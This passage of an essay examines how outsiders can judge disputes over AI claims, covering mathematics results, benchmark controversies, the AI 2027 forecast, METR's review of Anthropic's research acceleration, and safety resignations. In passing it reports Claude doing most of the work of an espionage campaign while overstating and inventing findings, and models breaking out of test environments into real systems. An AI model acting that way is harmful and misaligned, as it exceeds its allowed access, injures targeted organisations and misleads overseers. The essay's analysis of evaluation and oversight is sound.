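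OpenAI thought six of its ten attempts were probably right, but people had helped with those, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected public models to produce two or three correct solutions, so the result matched an informed forecast almost exactly.

The second report came in August, after Anthropic announced progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that even 100% would not be enough, because infinitely many zeros could lie off the line and still make up a vanishing share of the total. The magazine's reporter wrote that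 the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that even if he was very optimistic, he saw "no pathway" from approaches like Claude's to a proof.

Both reports corrected a real exaggeration or a likely misunderstanding. But an AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture three months after First Proof, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came less than seven months after First Proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, about three months after Maynard's remark.

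Maynard may still be right, because he was talking about particular approaches, and a proof by another route wouldn't contradict him. Howlett's sentence has not strictly been proved wrong either, since universities still employ mathematicians. The mistake was made by readers who took these statements as forecasts. Howlett had warned against this in his article, writing that a few months earlier AI would probably not have managed even a few valid solutions to problems at this level. When an ability has gone from almost nothing to two problems in ten within months, the present score is a poor guide to the next year.

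Public tests also don't measure what a company can do when it spends heavily. First Proof's organisers typed problems into models that anyone could use. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model for 88 hours, and one of its researchers put the computing cost at several million dollars (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The model also built on a strategy that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. No test of public models in February could have measured the effect of either the spending or the existing strategy.

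### Why some disputes ended quickly

| Dispute | What critics pointed to | Could outsiders repeat the check? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at MIT | Answers leaked into the prompts | Yes, with public data and code | Withdrawn after 9 days |
| Reflection 70B | Scores that nobody could reproduce | Yes, for the released model | Apology after 5 days; fraud never shown |
| Materials study | Implausible company and measurements | No | Disowned after 6 months |
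| Apple's puzzles | Unsolvable puzzles | Yes | Apple's team dropped them |
| Apple's puzzles | Answers cut off for length | Yes | Later tests went against the objection |
| AlphaChip | Worse results than older methods | Only in part | Unsettled after 5 years |
| AI mathematics | Failures on particular problems | Yes, for public models | Accurate, then overtaken within months |

Specific criticism did not settle these disputes. Markov named three kinds of competitor that he thought beat AlphaChip, but nobody outside Google could run the deciding comparison. Lawsen's point about answer length was wrong, but it was specific enough for other people to find the faulty assumption. If he had written only that Apple's experiment was unfair to the models, readers would have had nothing to correct.

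Access to the data made more difference. The two claims that collapsed within days were about a public dataset and a downloadable model. Only people at the author's own university could check the evidence behind the materials study, and they needed more than three months. The company that made the AlphaChip claim also holds the evidence, and no one can make it publish. In a new dispute, a non-expert can usually find out within minutes whether the model, data or test is public. If it is, an answer is likely within a week or two, so there's little reason to take a side on the first day. Otherwise, there may never be an answer.

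As in the case of Bloom's website, the critics' standing would have been a poor guide to whether they were right. Three undergraduates correctly disputed a paper by fifteen authors, some of them professors, and a rebuttal written as a joke correctly identified the unsolvable puzzles.

The type of error may explain part of the pattern. Leaked answers are easy to demonstrate, but a subtler flaw in the same public dataset might have gone unnoticed for years. Public data therefore make a quick answer more likely, but a claim that survives its first two weeks may still have a less obvious flaw.

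### Famous cases are not a random sample

Critics did well in most of these disputes, but that does not show that critics are usually right. People are more likely to remember a dispute that makes a good story, such as three students embarrassing their professors, than one in which the students misread a paper.

Suppose critics make 1,000 specific objections to AI claims in a year and only 100 are correct. If reporters and bloggers write up half of the correct ones and 2% of the mistaken ones, readers will hear about 50 correct objections and 18 mistaken ones. Judging by that coverage, they would think critics are right 74% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the same bias arises whenever a successful debunking is more likely to be reported than a failed one.

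Other omissions favour the companies. Some false claims go unchallenged, and some critics are right but have no audience. According to the BS Detector post, the materials paper would have got through peer review if it hadn't become famous, so lesser-known papers with similar faults may be in the journals now. Disputes over unpublished systems are also under-represented, because without a public test they tend to fade before they are settled.

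The Erdős episode of October 2025 has the same problem as an example, because it is famous partly for how plainly right Thomas Bloom was. A fairer sample would begin before anyone knew the outcomes. Someone could list every capability claim the main laboratories made in a single month, collect the specific objections to each, and check a year later how many of the objections had held up.

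## Disputes over AI safety claims

Outsiders could download Reflection 70B and find within days that it scored lower than its maker had reported. They can't run that kind of test on a company's assurance that its new model is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Later events rarely settle whether such an assurance was reasonable or careless, because a low probability is compatible with a disaster happening or not.

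### Quiet years and private tests

Suppose a company puts the annual chance of a catastrophe from its model at 0.1%, and a critic puts it at 5%. A year without a catastrophe is 99.9% likely if the company is right and 95% likely if the critic is, so it moves the odds in the company's favour by only about 5%. Ten such years would move them by a factor of about 1.7, but companies replace their models long before that. Track records don't help much either, since people's accuracy on near-term questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had no clear connection with how dangerous they thought AI was.

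Both sides therefore argue from indirect evidence, such as how well a model's safeguards withstand testers' attempts to get round them, and the company usually controls that evidence. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they worked. Neither critics nor defenders of the release would have had a proper independent test of that version to cite.

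### When a 5% danger is enough

The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. Suppose a non-expert thinks there is a 1% chance that a planned release is dangerous. A critic then raises an objection that is five times as likely to arise if the release is dangerous as if it is safe. The chance of danger rises to about 5%, so the company is still about 95% likely to be right. If the only question were who is right, the non-expert should side with the company.

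But suppose the harm would cost £1 billion, and a three-month delay costing £20 million would prevent it. Before the objection, the probability of harm was 1%, so releasing the model now had an expected cost of £10 million and the delay wasn't worth it. At 5%, the expected cost is £50 million, so the delay is worth it even though the critic is probably wrong. The delay becomes worthwhile once the probability exceeds 2%.

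The same calculation applies to critics who think a danger is exaggerated. If one of them persuades everyone to lower their estimate of a danger from 30% to 5%, their beliefs have changed a great deal, but they should still choose the delay.

A test is often cheaper than a delay. If a £1 million test could reliably show whether the objection is sound, the company could run it first and delay only if the objection held up. The expected cost would be £2 million: £1 million for the test plus a 5% chance of a £20 million delay. A delay that removed only a third of the danger would not be worthwhile, because it would cost £20 million and save about £17 million in expected losses.

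This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a bigger disaster. If the harm would cost £1 trillion, a one in 50,000 chance of it is enough to justify the £20 million delay, and nobody reading posts about a new model can tell one in 50,000 from one in five million. Precautions can also cause harm not counted in the £20 million, for example if the delayed model would have helped doctors. And because a critic nearly always turns up, an objection should raise the estimate from 1% to 5% only if it provides evidence beyond the fact that someone disagrees.

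### The AI 2027 timeline

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. The group supported the story with a statistical model of when AI would match the best human programmers.

Two months later, the blogger titotal (2025) published a long attack on that model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In it, he described himself as a computational physicist who was somewhat familiar with AI but not an expert. He could still examine the model in detail because the group had published its code, which was only about 300 lines.

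Much of the critique concerned one curve. The model tracks the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. One version assumes that each doubling of this length takes a tenth less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit within 50 months. The AI can then do tasks of any length by that date, and its starting point hardly matters. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work would take 27 months, and starting from one-second tasks would take only 43. With a constant doubling time of five months, the figures would be 37 and 96.

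Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, checked the critique for errors before it came out. He had already revised the model on 8 June, and titotal thought the revision resolved some of his objections but left most unresolved. Lifland replied that the model was still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it had allowed people like titotal to criticise it. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did.

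Other readers broadly accepted the technical points. One, who wrote the response *The practical value of flawed models*, had run the code before reading the critique and found the curve suspicious, but had missed how odd it was, along with several other problems. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title.

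A non-expert who had moved to an earlier date because of the model should have moved back. Someone who had never relied on it had little reason to change their estimate, because faults in one argument for an early date are not evidence for a late one. Later evidence favoured the early dates. Commenting in November on findings described below, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at Anthropic was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Whether AI will take over its own research in 2027 is still unknown, but titotal's critique, though largely right about the model, would have been a poor reason to expect slow progress.

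The critic titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on what he called "shoddy toy models". He had a point, because whether a small risk justifies action depends on what someone stands to lose by acting. A government can sensibly pay for an emergency plan against a 5% danger, but a student who leaves university because of a 5% chance that degrees will soon be worthless is very likely to regret it. The critique could therefore give the student a good reason to stay without giving the government any reason to drop its plan.

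### An espionage campaign run by AI

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had caught what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

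Some security researchers were doubtful. Dan Tentler told the technology site Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont thought the attackers had invented nothing new. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders.

Anthropic had also supplied some of the doubters' best evidence. It wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the attackers had to check its results. The day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected a statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second.

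The critics raised different doubts, which a non-expert could easily have confused. Few denied that an attack had taken place. They mostly disputed how much of it the AI had done and how much that mattered. The AI's share of the work can be a misleading measure, since Claude could have carried out 90% of the steps while people made every decision that counted. Outsiders couldn't check Claude's actual share because Anthropic had the logs.

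Later events have weakened the broader doubt that AI systems could do much of this work themselves. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents can't confirm that Claude did 80–90% of the work in 2025, when the models were weaker, but they do show that people who took the doubts as a reason to relax were wrong.

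Most people who had to act on the 2025 announcement didn't need to know how much of the work Claude had done. A hospital IT manager who responded by installing security updates a few weeks early would have spent little and made the hospital safer, whether Claude's share was 90% or 30%.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In both of these disputes, the critics accused someone of exaggerating a danger. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic for understating one.

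AI companies now use their models to help build better ones. If this speeds up progress enough, people will have less time to test each model before the next one arrives, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such a speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

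Anthropic wrote in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also disclosed that Claude was writing a large majority of the code it added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

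A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was accurate. But a reader who knows the threshold is two will take "not yet" to mean Anthropic was on the safe side of it. If the wording had been "roughly two", the same reader would have understood that nobody could be sure.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic about risk was fairly narrow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made the answers almost useless as evidence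 about risk.

METR also published its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewing internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

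The uncertainty is large. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that its members were not unanimous. The public part of the case rests on a combined benchmark score, which has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

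Anthropic mostly conceded. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones.

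When a company concedes a critic's point, the concession is usually strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic's interests, however, were mixed. Reaching the threshold is awkward for a company that promises caution, but investors may well welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

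*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He wrote that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, but two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier".

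By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Few people could know better than Robinson how OpenAI prepares its safety reports, but "broken" is too vague to check, and so is OpenAI's reply.

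Companies with thousands of employees will always have some who leave unhappy, so two resignations are weak evidence by themselves. Hubinger's agreement is more informative because he stayed and had more to lose by speaking. But it isn't independent of Coxon's view, because they worked at the same company, saw much of the same evidence and probably discussed it with the same colleagues.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave while the company was preparing to go public. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, and it counters the suspicion that warnings from AI companies are a form of advertising. It is not evidence that he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

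He was an excellent witness to what people inside the companies think. He wrote that some of them believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and Hubinger promptly confirmed it. His three years of training models gave him much less of an advantage in judging how likely a disaster is. He told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." That is a general argument about incentives, which readers can judge without trusting him. A specific example of Anthropic cutting corners would have been more informative, because the company would have had to deny it, explain it or stay silent.

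### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Former employees usually can't publish a company's confidential data, and METR could publish only part of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

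Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have been able to guess what such evidence would show, because people inside the companies had been warning loudly for months that what they knew was alarming. He was surprised that METR's report surprised anyone. He is right that outsiders can learn something about the evidence from the warnings of people who have seen it. How much they can learn depends on whether those people would have given the same warnings whatever the evidence showed.

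How much a warning should change an outsider's mind depends heavily on what the people giving it expected before they saw the evidence. The percentages below are invented to illustrate this. Suppose 60% of insiders would sound the alarm if the hidden evidence were alarming, and 40% would do so even if it weren't, because many of them joined the company already worried about AI. An insider's alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and an outsider who thought it 30% likely that progress had doubled should move to about 39%. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. If evaluators like these would report a doubling 70% of the time when it had happened and 10% of the time when it hadn't, their report has a likelihood ratio of 7, and the same outsider should move to 75%.

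Careful outsiders who relied on public information had reached a lower figure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably think that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The company's unreleased models ruled that out, but outsiders could not have discovered this through better reasoning because they had no access to those models.

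People who comment on a redacted report can also seem to provide independent evidence when they don't. Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She inferred from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. To estimate how much faster its researchers must be working, she calculated that doubling overall progress would require training methods to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power supplies the rest. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, their labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She settled on about ten times because ideas also get harder to find.

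Cotra noted that the result of her calculation fits the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported. But that figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Her calculation is a useful check on whether the published findings are consistent, but it adds no new evidence, so a non-expert who counted her as a second evaluator would be counting METR's evaluation twice.

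### What access changes

Independent evaluators can find out things that outsiders can't, and unlike departing employees, they decide what to look for before they know what they will find. The terms of their access affect how much weight their conclusions deserve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. When a company has a veto, readers can't know how many critical reviews it has stopped, so a favourable one is weaker evidence. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove confidential details, but METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when a removal mattered.

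Readers still depended on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as the evaluators put it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to try to see the redacted material. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to use its legal powers to demand the documents.

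Anthropic's agreement rules out the possibility that METR obviously misread the data, since the company had the same documents and could have objected. The agreement is weaker evidence about the size of the speed-up, because METR disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

A second team of evaluators with the same access could show whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly, but it would still see only what Anthropic chose to provide. Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's eleven-week evaluation. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.
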